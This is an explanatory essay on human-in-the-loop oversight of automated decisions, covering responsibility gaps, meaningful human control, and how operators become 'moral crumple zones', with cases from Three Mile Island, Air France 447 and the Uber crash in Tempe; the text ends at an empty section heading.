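# Agency and Responsibility in Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of Automated Decisions

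## What "human in the loop" means and what it assumes about the person

"Human in the loop" means that a machine recommends a decision and a person must approve it before it takes effect. The decision might be to fire a weapon, stop a benefit payment or turn down a job applicant. Governments, armed forces and companies use the phrase to reassure people about automation. Human review is the most commonly proposed safeguard for AI in high-stakes settings, according to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing.

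People expect the reviewer, the person who approves a decision, to catch the machine's mistakes and to answer for the decision if a mistake gets through. British weapons policy combines these expectations. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI, quotes the government's promise that human control of its weapons is an "absolute guarantee" of oversight and of accountability for their use. People disagree about whether a reviewer can do either, and about who is really acting when a person and a machine produce a decision together.

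### The control loop

The "loop" in "human in the loop" comes from engineering. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the temperature someone has set, and switches the heater on or off. The room warms or cools, and the thermostat measures the new temperature. Engineers call this feedback, and it allows the system to correct its own errors.

In some loops, a person does the comparing and acting. *The Human Operator in Control Systems* (Bekey, 1969), a NASA-sponsored tutorial, describes a tracking task in which an operator watches a display of the gap between where something is and where it should be, and moves a joystick to close it. After the machine responds, the display shows the gap that remains. Research on such tasks began with tank turrets and anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War. Bekey treats the operator as "an element in a control system"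 and compares people and machines as components. In his comparison, people cope better with unexpected events, are cheap and light, and run on less than 100 watts, but they also get bored, tired and distracted.

The phrase is older than Bekey's tutorial. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, found its first clear appearance in print in a 1958 US Naval Research Laboratory report, and the same idea in work on missile fire control from 1954. The 1954 engineers admired the operator's ability to adapt, but it complicated their equations. They wanted the behaviour required of the operator to be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier", and machinery to replace the operator wherever feasible. They also saw a use for people as safety monitors, but considered that a separate job from being a human in the loop.

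By 1988 designers of simulations were using "human in the loop" for exercises in which real people act in real time, and by 1993 machine learning researchers were using it for people who train an algorithm. Military writers applied it to drones and other weapons, and a European Commission expert group included it in AI ethics guidelines in 2019. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the idea to three fields. In aviation, the user must prevent accidental harm; with weapons, a person must authorise serious actions; and in machine learning, a person's corrections become training data. The user of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks of many steps partly by itself, may now have all three jobs at once.

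Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the "human in the loop" metaphor no longer makes sense. In a control loop, information flows in from sensors and instructions flow back to the machinery. When people ask a colleague to keep them "in the loop", they only want to know what is going on. Systems that decide about loans or benefits also lack a loop's return path, since information arrives from many places and decisions are not routinely sent back to them. Wilson and colleagues use the word "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for talk of a human in the loop that makes a product look good without showing what the human does. Without a return path, a reviewer can still stop a bad decision, but one who never hears how past decisions turned out has little chance to get better at it.

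### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a decision waits for a person's approval, so nothing happens if the person does nothing. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) classified weapons this way, by whether a person must order the attack, can only call it off, or has no part in it. Outside weapons, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) gives health informatics as a common setting for humans in the loop and industrial robots for humans on the loop. Its example for humans out of the loop is collision detection, where a person may react too slowly to help.

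Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. An influential scale of automation puts the two at adjacent levels. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux argue that this single step changes the person's role in kind, because the process can now go ahead without them.

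They also warn that requiring a person's approval does not guarantee oversight. Someone who must click "approve" on every case is in the loop, but may click with little thought and not be overseeing anything. A well-prepared person on the loop, with the means to intervene, could give better protection.

Over time, people have moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". In its 2009 *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, a long-term plan for drones, the US Air Force expected people to be "monitoring the execution of certain decisions" and left political and military leaders to decide who would be responsible for mistakes. The practitioners quoted in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) treat approval by a person as today's default and widely expect to move to supervision. One, speaking of the energy industry, hoped to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system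 grows.

Official usage is looser than these definitions. The European expert group described a human in the loop as someone *able* to intervene in every decision cycle, which might also describe a person on the loop. US defence officials have often said that their department's policy guarantees a human in the loop, but Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) pointed out that the department had never had such a policy. Partly for this reason, much of the weapons debate has turned to "meaningful human control", the demand that control be real and not only formal.

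### An invented case: the benefits office

A software vendor sells a benefits office a model that gives each claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. A manager decides to flag every claim scoring above 80 and requires each caseworker to handle 70 flags a day, which leaves six minutes for each flag in a seven-hour day. No payment stops until a caseworker approves the flag.

One flag concerns a family that receives a monthly bank transfer from a relative who is paying back a loan. The model classifies the transfers as a sign of undeclared wages. A letter in the file explains the loan, but the caseworker's screen does not show that part of the file. The caseworker approves the flag, and the family wrongly loses its income.

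The caseworker here is in the loop. If payments stopped automatically unless the caseworker objected within a day, the caseworker would be on the loop. If the score alone stopped payments, no one would be in or on the loop.

The elements are realistic, although practice differs between countries. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, reports that US federal agencies increasingly use AI to detect fraud, and counts over-reliance on its risk scores among the predictable habits of examiners under pressure. The British benefits department, by contrast, stated in a written answer in October 2026 that it does not use AI or machine learning models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

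The family would have kept its money if any one of the score, the threshold or the approval had been absent. The model produced the score, but the vendor built the model, the manager chose the threshold and the pace, and the caseworker clicked to give the final approval. It is harder to say who should answer to the family than who did what, partly because "responsible" has several meanings.

### Causing, answering, blame and liability

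Road accidents show the differences. If a delivery driver has a first seizure without warning and the van hits a cyclist, the driver *caused* the harm, but few people would blame them for it. The depot manager was miles away but is *answerable*, which means the manager owes the cyclist's family an explanation and justification of how the firm checks its drivers' health. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading messages is *to blame*, because they knew the danger and could have put the phone down. In many legal systems, the firm is *liable* for damage that a careless driver does on the job, which means it must pay even if it trained and supervised the driver properly.

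The four can fall on four different parties. In the benefits office, the vendor, the manager and the caseworker all helped to cause the loss. This does not mean that all of them are to blame, or that a court would make any of them pay. The family may still not know whom to ask for an explanation.

Blame has the most demanding conditions. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that people are morally responsible for something only if they have the power to affect it, know enough about the situation, and are in control of their own actions. They warn against reading this as a legal definition. They argue that a reviewer who meets these three conditions and also wants to do the job properly is effective. If they are right, a reviewer's ability to catch errors and responsibility for missing them depend on largely the same conditions.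 For example, a caseworker who cannot see the letter is badly placed to catch the error and, for the same reason, is a poor candidate for blame.

Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same thing, so the manager may well meet the conditions that the caseworker does not. It is also possible that nobody meets them. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when someone seems to owe an answer for a harm but nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.

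### Five assumptions about the reviewer

Anyone who relies on a human in the loop as a safeguard makes five assumptions, usually without stating them, and each can be false. They assume that the reviewer is separate from the machine, understands the case, is free to disagree, has the time and authority to do so, and would reach the same result as any other competent person.

**The reviewer is separate from the machine.** A check is worth most when it is independent. Anderson and Fort observe that the European definitions treat human and system as distinct, with the human steering from outside. Baum and Laux test for independence by asking whether the person could, at least in principle, have reached the same judgement by other means. A judge who reads a risk score alongside the case file passes this test, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality display does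 not. A hospital doctor falls in between if years of computer alerts have shaped their sense of which patients are in danger, because they rely on that sense even when they overrule the computer. The assumption fails for the caseworker if their idea of a suspicious claim comes from the claims that the model has flagged.

**The reviewer understands the case.** *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that to spot an error in a piece of analysis, a reviewer must already know the right answer or work it out. That takes the same time and expertise that the machine was meant to save. The paper makes this argument about general-purpose AI and considers narrower tools easier to oversee. A fraud score is a narrow tool, but the caseworker has much the same problem, since the only way to learn that the transfers repay a loan is to investigate them. A reviewer who sees a score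 and a summary, without the evidence behind them, does not understand the case well enough to spot an error.

Putting a human in the loop assumes that the reviewer is free to disagree with the machine. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", choices that appear to change something but do not, such as a broken stop button. If reviewers must file a report to override the machine but not to approve its output, those with a doubt they cannot readily explain may let the output stand. Reviewers may also show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even against the evidence, which experiments try to measure. But they do not always defer. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) drew on transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded middling scores and seldom changed a decision to fit the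 machine's assessment.

**The reviewer has the time and authority to act on a disagreement.** A reviewer may be willing to object but have no practical way to do so. Six minutes might be enough to read a score and a summary, but it is hardly enough to phone the family and wait for a bank statement. A caseworker lacks the necessary authority if they can mark a flag as doubtful but only the manager can cancel it, or if they can clear one family but have no say over the threshold that will flag the next.

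**The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't specify which human, so it assumes that any competent person would do as well as another.** Early engineers knew that operators differ. Bekey lists variation between operators as a primary design problem, and one of his remedies was to design around averages. Anderson and Fort propose a scale for people's part in making technology, and its lowest grade of inclusion is for those whom developers see as "replaceable by any other human". The assumption is false wherever the result depends on who has the job. A caseworker who has seen relatives lend each other money might recognise the family's transfers at once, while an equally well-trained colleague might see hidden wages.

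Many critics of human review accept this picture of the reviewer and want employers to make it true, for example by giving reviewers more time or better information. Feminist scholars in science and technology studies, which examines how people make and use science and technology and what part both play in social life, question the picture itself. They ask whose work and whose bodies a system depends on, and whom its designers have in mind when they speak of "the human". Lucy Suchman studies remotely controlled weapons and, as Linköping University's *Meaningful Human Control* describes her research, asks whose bodies those systems incorporate and what follows for social justice. She has also criticised the military idea of a decision loop. Donna Haraway rejects the ideal of a detached observer who sees everything from nowhere in particular. These scholars mainly dispute the first and last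 assumptions, because they doubt that a separate, interchangeable person was ever available to put in the loop.

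## The case for a named person who decides and answers

Some people would want a human decision-maker even if the machine made fewer mistakes. They think a particular person should have to explain a decision that harms someone and take the blame if it was wrong, and that no machine can do either. Philosophers developed the most careful version of this view for learning machines and autonomous weapons, but much of it also applies to decisions in a benefits office.

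### The responsibility gap, premise by premise

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives.

This principle gives clear answers for ordinary machines. By explaining in the operating manual how a machine will behave, the manufacturer passes control to the operator. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

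Learning machines disrupt this arrangement because they change their own rules while they run. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day makes an executive wait half an hour and miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift's settings had changed since it left the factory. Inspecting the lift's neural network would not have helped either, because such a network contains no readable list of what it has learned. Some errors are also inevitable when a machine learns by trial and error.

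Matthias adds two practical premises. Human experts often cannot supervise these machines, because the machine has more information than they do, works too fast, or would cost too much to watch. Societies also will not give up the machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. He concludes that there is a growing class of harms over which nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible. Some accidents have always been nobody's fault. If a Mars rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm while its operator on Earth waits 20 minutes for each signal, society bears the loss. Matthias worries that such cases will become common.

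The inference from "nobody could predict this error" to "nobody is responsible for it" is the step most open to challenge. A lift manufacturer may know that a few people will wait far too long, but not which people. Matthias replies that a statistic does not guarantee against errors, so it does not settle who is responsible for one. He accepts that a manufacturer who failed to advertise the dangers might be responsible for selling the lift, but treats this as a separate question from responsibility for the error. His critics can reasonably say that the two questions are the same, because people often answer for risks they chose to impose.

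Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, finds a similar gap in war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers who could be responsible:

- **The programmers** are not responsible if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or if it has learned to make choices that they could neither predict nor control. He compares them to the parents of children who have left home.
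- **The commander** accepts a risk by sending the weapon into battle, as with artillery shells that may land off target. But the more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choices.
- **The machine** cannot be responsible because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.

Sparrow also argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. He allows for occasional accidents, but rejects any weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. Matthias wants morality and law to adapt to learning machines, whereas Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. Sparrow's argument is about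 weapons much more autonomous than those of 2007, which he thought were still comparable to other long-range weapons.

Having a person approve each attack seems to close the responsibility gap, because that person can know the facts, refuse, explain the decision and be punished for it. Matthias considers this "trivial solution" for a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, with an expert who checks each diagnosis and takes responsibility for it. He rejects it because the machine is meant for places that have no expert. Sparrow accepts that human approval would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but he expects armed forces to abandon it as combat becomes too fast for people and enemies attack the communication links between weapons and their operators.

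Sparrow also doubts that human approval fully solves the problem, even while it remains in place. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns sensor data into icons that mark other aircraft as friend or foe, and asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible for firing if an icon is wrong. The caseworker in the benefits office is in much the same position. The office has trained staff, so Matthias's reason for rejecting the trivial solution does not apply directly. But if the office allows only six minutes for each flag because a proper investigation costs too much, it has the economic problem Matthias described.

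Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a different solution, "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for whatever the machines do. The head of a benefits agency could make such a promise, and a family would then know whom to ask for an explanation. The promise is a weaker basis for blame, because it gives the agency head no control over the family's case.

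### Meaningful human control

A person's approval can carry this much moral weight only if it involves real control. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, tried to set out what this requires. The British government had promised that weapons would always be under human control. Yet its defence ministry had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be legal. Article 36 observed that a person always sets some of the limits of a weapon's mission, so a promise of human control means little unless the government says how much.

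The group Article 36 demanded "meaningful human control" over each individual attack, with at least three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the area, the objectives, the likely effects and the reasons for suggesting a particular object as a target. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In a later briefing for members of parliament, the group said that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells them to (Article 36, 2015).

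Article 36 also argued that people should decide no matter how well machines perform. The laws of war forbid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage, but no formula defines what is excessive, so commanders have to make a moral judgement. According to Article 36, the law gets its force from people who could break it and repeatedly choose to comply, so letting machines make these judgements would change the nature of the law.

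The idea spread quickly. IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* quoted Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, telling the Human Rights Council that human rights require people to keep "meaningful control over weapons of war". In 2016, Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic (IHRC) addressed a memorandum on the idea, *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, to delegates at UN weapons talks.

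The benefits office meets some of Article 36's requirements. A caseworker must take a positive action, a click, before any payment stops, and the office could hold the caseworker accountable for it. But the caseworker does not have adequate information, because the screen leaves out the letter that explains the bank transfers. The caseworker's control is therefore not meaningful by this standard, even if the office holds them accountable.

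### Tracking and tracing

Article 36 listed requirements for an attack, but engineers and officials still lacked a general theory of meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, based on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people control an action when the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with agoraphobia may see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to act on it, so the process does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply these ideas to whole systems of people and machines and propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control, called tracking and tracing.

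Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. To make this precise, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose an officer uses a system to find out whether children are present at a target. The system tracks the presence of children if both of these statements are true:

- If children were not present, the system would not report that they were.
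- If children were present, the system would report that they were.

These statements are about what would happen if the facts were different, so a system can give the right answer today and still fail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. They suggest setting a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose rather than demanding perfection.

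Tracing means that the outcome leads back to at least one person who designs or uses the system and is in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that people may rightly blame or criticise them for those effects. The person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver who cannot avoid a crash is still responsible because they chose to drink before driving. Similarly, a pilot trapped by an aircraft's automated systems may be responsible for not checking beforehand whether those systems would allow them to do their duty. Designers must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

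In the benefits office, the decision should depend on whether the family is hiding income. The family is not, but the model flags it for its regular transfers, much as the classifier responded to snow. A caseworker could correct this, since the tracking condition applies to people and machines together. But this caseworker cannot see the letter, so the payment would stop whether the transfers were wages or loan repayments. One error would not prove that the office fails the tracking condition, but the same thing would happen to any honest family in the same position.

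Whether the office meets the tracing condition depends on what each person knows. Suppose the vendor's engineers know the model cannot distinguish loan repayments from wages, but assume the office will check. The manager accepts responsibility for the office's decisions, but thinks the scores are more reliable than they are. The caseworker expects blame for a wrong approval, but does not know how the model works. Then no one understands both the system's limits and their own responsibility for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same problem when programmers leave responsibility to commanders who overestimate the weapon. They call this a responsibility gap and propose better training as part of the remedy.

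So an office can require a person's approval for every decision and still fail both conditions, or meet both without requiring it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think an autonomous weapon could be under meaningful human control without a person deciding on each attack shortly before it happens, if people understood the system well and used it only in suitable conditions. They disagree with critics who say a person must always make that decision. On their account, the named person could be a well-informed manager who sets the threshold rather than a caseworker who approves each decision.

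The theory gives the family only limited protection. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. A manager who wanted to cut spending, and knew that the model would flag honest families, could satisfy both conditions. That manager would be to blame, but the family would still have no income. The tracing condition also does not require anyone to tell the family who is responsible.

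### Is there really a gap?

Several philosophers think Matthias and Sparrow were too quick to excuse the people involved. Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon causes harm, even if they do not control each of its choices, and can be responsible because they are in command. Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees holding someone responsible as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. Peter Königs argues, more cautiously, that those who believe in gaps have not made clear when they occur, or why we should worry about them if they do. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a paper in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, also rejects Sparrow's argument and finds nothing wrong in principle with fully autonomous weapons.

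Himmelreich's argument works well for the benefits office. The manager cannot predict which family will lose its income by mistake, but chooses the threshold and the six minutes, and could find out how often the flags are wrong. If the manager never checked, blaming them seems fair. For a fixed model in a well-documented office, there may be no gap in blame. Matthias's argument is stronger for machines that keep changing after testing.

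Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci reply that Matthias described only one of several responsibility gaps, the lack of anyone to blame. They call this the culpability gap and add three more. A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their own part in a decision to those it affects, and a public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from an institution. An active responsibility gap exists when the people who build and use a system do not see preventing harm as their job, or cannot do it.

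Each can exist without the others. Even if everyone agrees that the manager is to blame, the caseworker may be unable to say why the model flagged the family, and the agency may have no explanation to give. The vendor's engineers may still assume that the office should fix any errors. This reply seems right, and it changes what a named person is for. Blaming the manager gives the family someone to be angry with, but they also need an explanation they can challenge, so someone must be able to find out what happened.

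### A judgement by someone who understands

Someone who thinks there is no responsibility gap might still want a person to decide, for the sake of human dignity. According to this argument, a decision that could take away a person's life, freedom or livelihood should come from someone who can understand what that loss would mean to them. A machine can process facts about a family's income, but it has never needed to buy food or worried about the rent. If the argument is right, the family can justifiably object to a fully automated decision even when it is correct.

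Pope Leo XIV (2026) gives a current version of this view in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, his speech on 30 October 2026 to a meeting that included leading AI scientists. He quoted his own encyclical on AI, which teaches that AI systems have no body, do not experience joy or pain, and do not know from the inside what love, work or responsibility mean. He added that giving them legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity", in the English version quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*.

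Leo XIV also said that people must never delegate certain decisions. He was concerned that someone on a target list or in a border-control database could become a mere data point. He asked that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force always remain subject to human oversight that is "effective, informed and responsible". A decision can be subject to oversight without a person making it, so someone on the loop might satisfy this wording. He also called for institutions with shared standards, independent supervision and clear accountability, so that people could question decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm.

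Catholic Culture's *Pope applauds institute’s attention to AI* reports that in August 2026 the Pope also told the International Institute of Administrative Sciences that entrusting decisions about human life to machines was one of today's serious problems.

The main problem with the dignity argument is that many human decisions would fail the same test. Sparrow later argued that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy combatants, or even show disrespect. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that autonomous weapons are no different in this way from weapons that armies already use. A gunner who shells a distant position knows nothing about the people there. Similarly, a caseworker who spends six minutes on a score and a summary is able to understand what losing an income means, but has little chance to do so. The dignity argument therefore requires someone to pay real attention to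 the case as well as approve the decision, and that attention is harder to provide for 70 flags a day.

### Which assumptions the view needs

The case for a named person needs only some of the five assumptions behind human review.

The case for a named person depends on the assumption that the person understands what they are deciding. Matthias makes knowledge of the facts a condition of responsibility, Article 36 asks for adequate information, and the tracing condition requires someone who can understand the system. These are different kinds of understanding. A manager can satisfy the tracing condition by knowing how the model tends to fail, without having read the family's file, whereas the dignity argument requires someone to understand that family's situation.

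The person who answers for a decision also needs to be free to disagree with the system, because it is unfair to blame someone for a choice they could not have made differently. They need enough time and authority to act on that disagreement. For example, a manager who answers for the whole system needs the power to change the threshold or stop using the model.

The case for a named person mostly does not depend on the person being separate from the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which people decide, and still expect to find a responsible person. Some independence matters when a reviewer must answer for a particular case, as Sparrow's pilot shows, but a person can rely heavily on a machine and still be responsible for choosing to do so.

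The argument also doesn't need the assumption that any competent person would do as well as another, and should probably drop it. Naming someone makes one particular person, with their own knowledge and position, answerable. An employer who names someone without checking what that person knows and can change has not met the argument's conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people legally responsible when they lack the relevant kind of control may be unfair to them and hard to enforce in court.

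## The reviewer who takes the blame without having control

If the family in the benefits office complains, the agency can truthfully reply that a trained caseworker approved the decision. That reply draws attention to the person with the least influence over the model, the threshold and the pace of work. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that this often happens when automated systems fail.

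Elish calls the operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone" when that person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the operator's expense, whether or not anyone planned it.

Elish argues that automation has spread control among designers, software, managers and regulators, while responsibility has stayed with the nearest operator. For example, software now flies an airliner for most of a flight, but a US regulation has for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it. She focuses mainly on how the public assigns blame, which she thinks can influence official reports and the law.

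### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, part of the core of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. Water in one set of pipes carried heat away from the core and passed it to water in a second set, which turned to steam and drove a turbine. If the water stopped circulating in either set, the core could overheat. Elish describes what went wrong:

1. At 4 am, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water in the second set. The reactor shut itself down, as its designers intended.
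2. A valve opened to relieve pressure in the core and then jammed open, so cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through, because two days earlier someone had left valves closed after a test. Nothing in the control room showed this.
3. The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off emergency pumps that had started automatically.

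The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of the core melted. According to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the accident would have remained minor if the operators had not mistakenly turned off the pumps.

Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A later Associated Press story also led with human error, and mentioned only at the end that the plant's design had made it especially hard to control. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found a series of "human, institutional, and mechanical failures" and said that deficient training had left the operators unprepared. A shift supervisor told the commission that the control room never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Even so, the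 commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. She objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error, even though managers' and designers' mistakes are human errors too. The clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it.

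### Air France 447

In 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Brazil to France crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus software normally blocks commands that would make the aircraft stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. If the software loses the data it needs, control passes to the pilots without this protection.

On Flight 447, ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of the two junior pilots pulled back on his stick, which raised the nose, and a recorded voice warned of a stall. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. He kept pulling back while his colleague pushed forward, and neither knew what the other was doing, because the two sticks in an Airbus don't move together.

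The stall warning also misled the pilots. The wings should have met the air at about 3 degrees, but the angle eventually reached 41. The computer treated such an extreme reading as invalid and stopped the warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

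French investigators listed several causes, including the frozen sensors, the feedback from the aircraft's systems, and the crew's training and responses. American news reports focused on the pilots, who had lost "cognitive control" of the situation. CNN explained only in the second half of its story that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

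Elish thinks the way regulators certify autopilots made this outcome likely. They certify an autopilot as a separate product that works only under certain conditions. When it reaches its limits, it counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The certificate does not cover whether a pilot who has spent years mostly monitoring a computer can use that time well. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can be at fault.

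A software vendor could create the same problem in the benefits office by testing how well its fraud score predicts fraud, but not whether a caseworker can tell in six minutes when the score is wrong.

### When the machine takes the blame

Operators do not always become moral crumple zones. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. In Elish's account, if a technician quickly entered a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error indicating that it had not, so the technician gave the dose again. The *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a 1986 headline, and many lawsuits targeted the manufacturer.

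Elish gives several reasons why the technicians escaped blame. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. After a sudden disaster, by contrast, journalists look for a cause before anyone has investigated. The technicians also could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. Finally, the machine clearly failed to do what its designers intended, whereas Elish says the systems at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 performed as designed.

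That last contrast is doubtful for Three Mile Island, where a valve jammed. Whether the operator appeared able to prevent the harm seems to explain more. People could easily imagine a better crew leaving the pumps on or lowering the nose, but not a better technician noticing an invisible overdose. If this is right, a human in the loop is especially likely to be blamed, because they reviewed every harmful decision and formally could have refused it.

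### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was on the loop, meaning that the car drove itself and she was there to intervene. Elish discusses the crash, but wrote before the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). NTSB investigators used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the last six seconds before the crash.

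| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds off braking for one second and gives no alert | Is looking down |
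| About 1 | Is still holding off braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Is travelling at 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel |

The software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause sudden, unnecessary braking.

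Uber had also made the car more dependent on its driver. It switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving tests, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and cut the speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber also stopped putting a second operator in each car about five months before the crash.

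The evidence against Vasquez was strong too. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone.

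The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority. Readers can easily take "probable cause" and "contributing factor" as a ranking of blame, which the NTSB does not assign.

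The criminal case focused on the driver. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and recommended that police investigate Vasquez further, Fortune (2019) reported. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the prosecutor's office gave no reasons. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road, NHPR reported. Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

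Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and the governor of Arizona suspended its tests. But only Vasquez faced criminal punishment, although Uber had made the decisions about the delay, the Volvo's braking and the second operator.

### Does this excuse careless operators?

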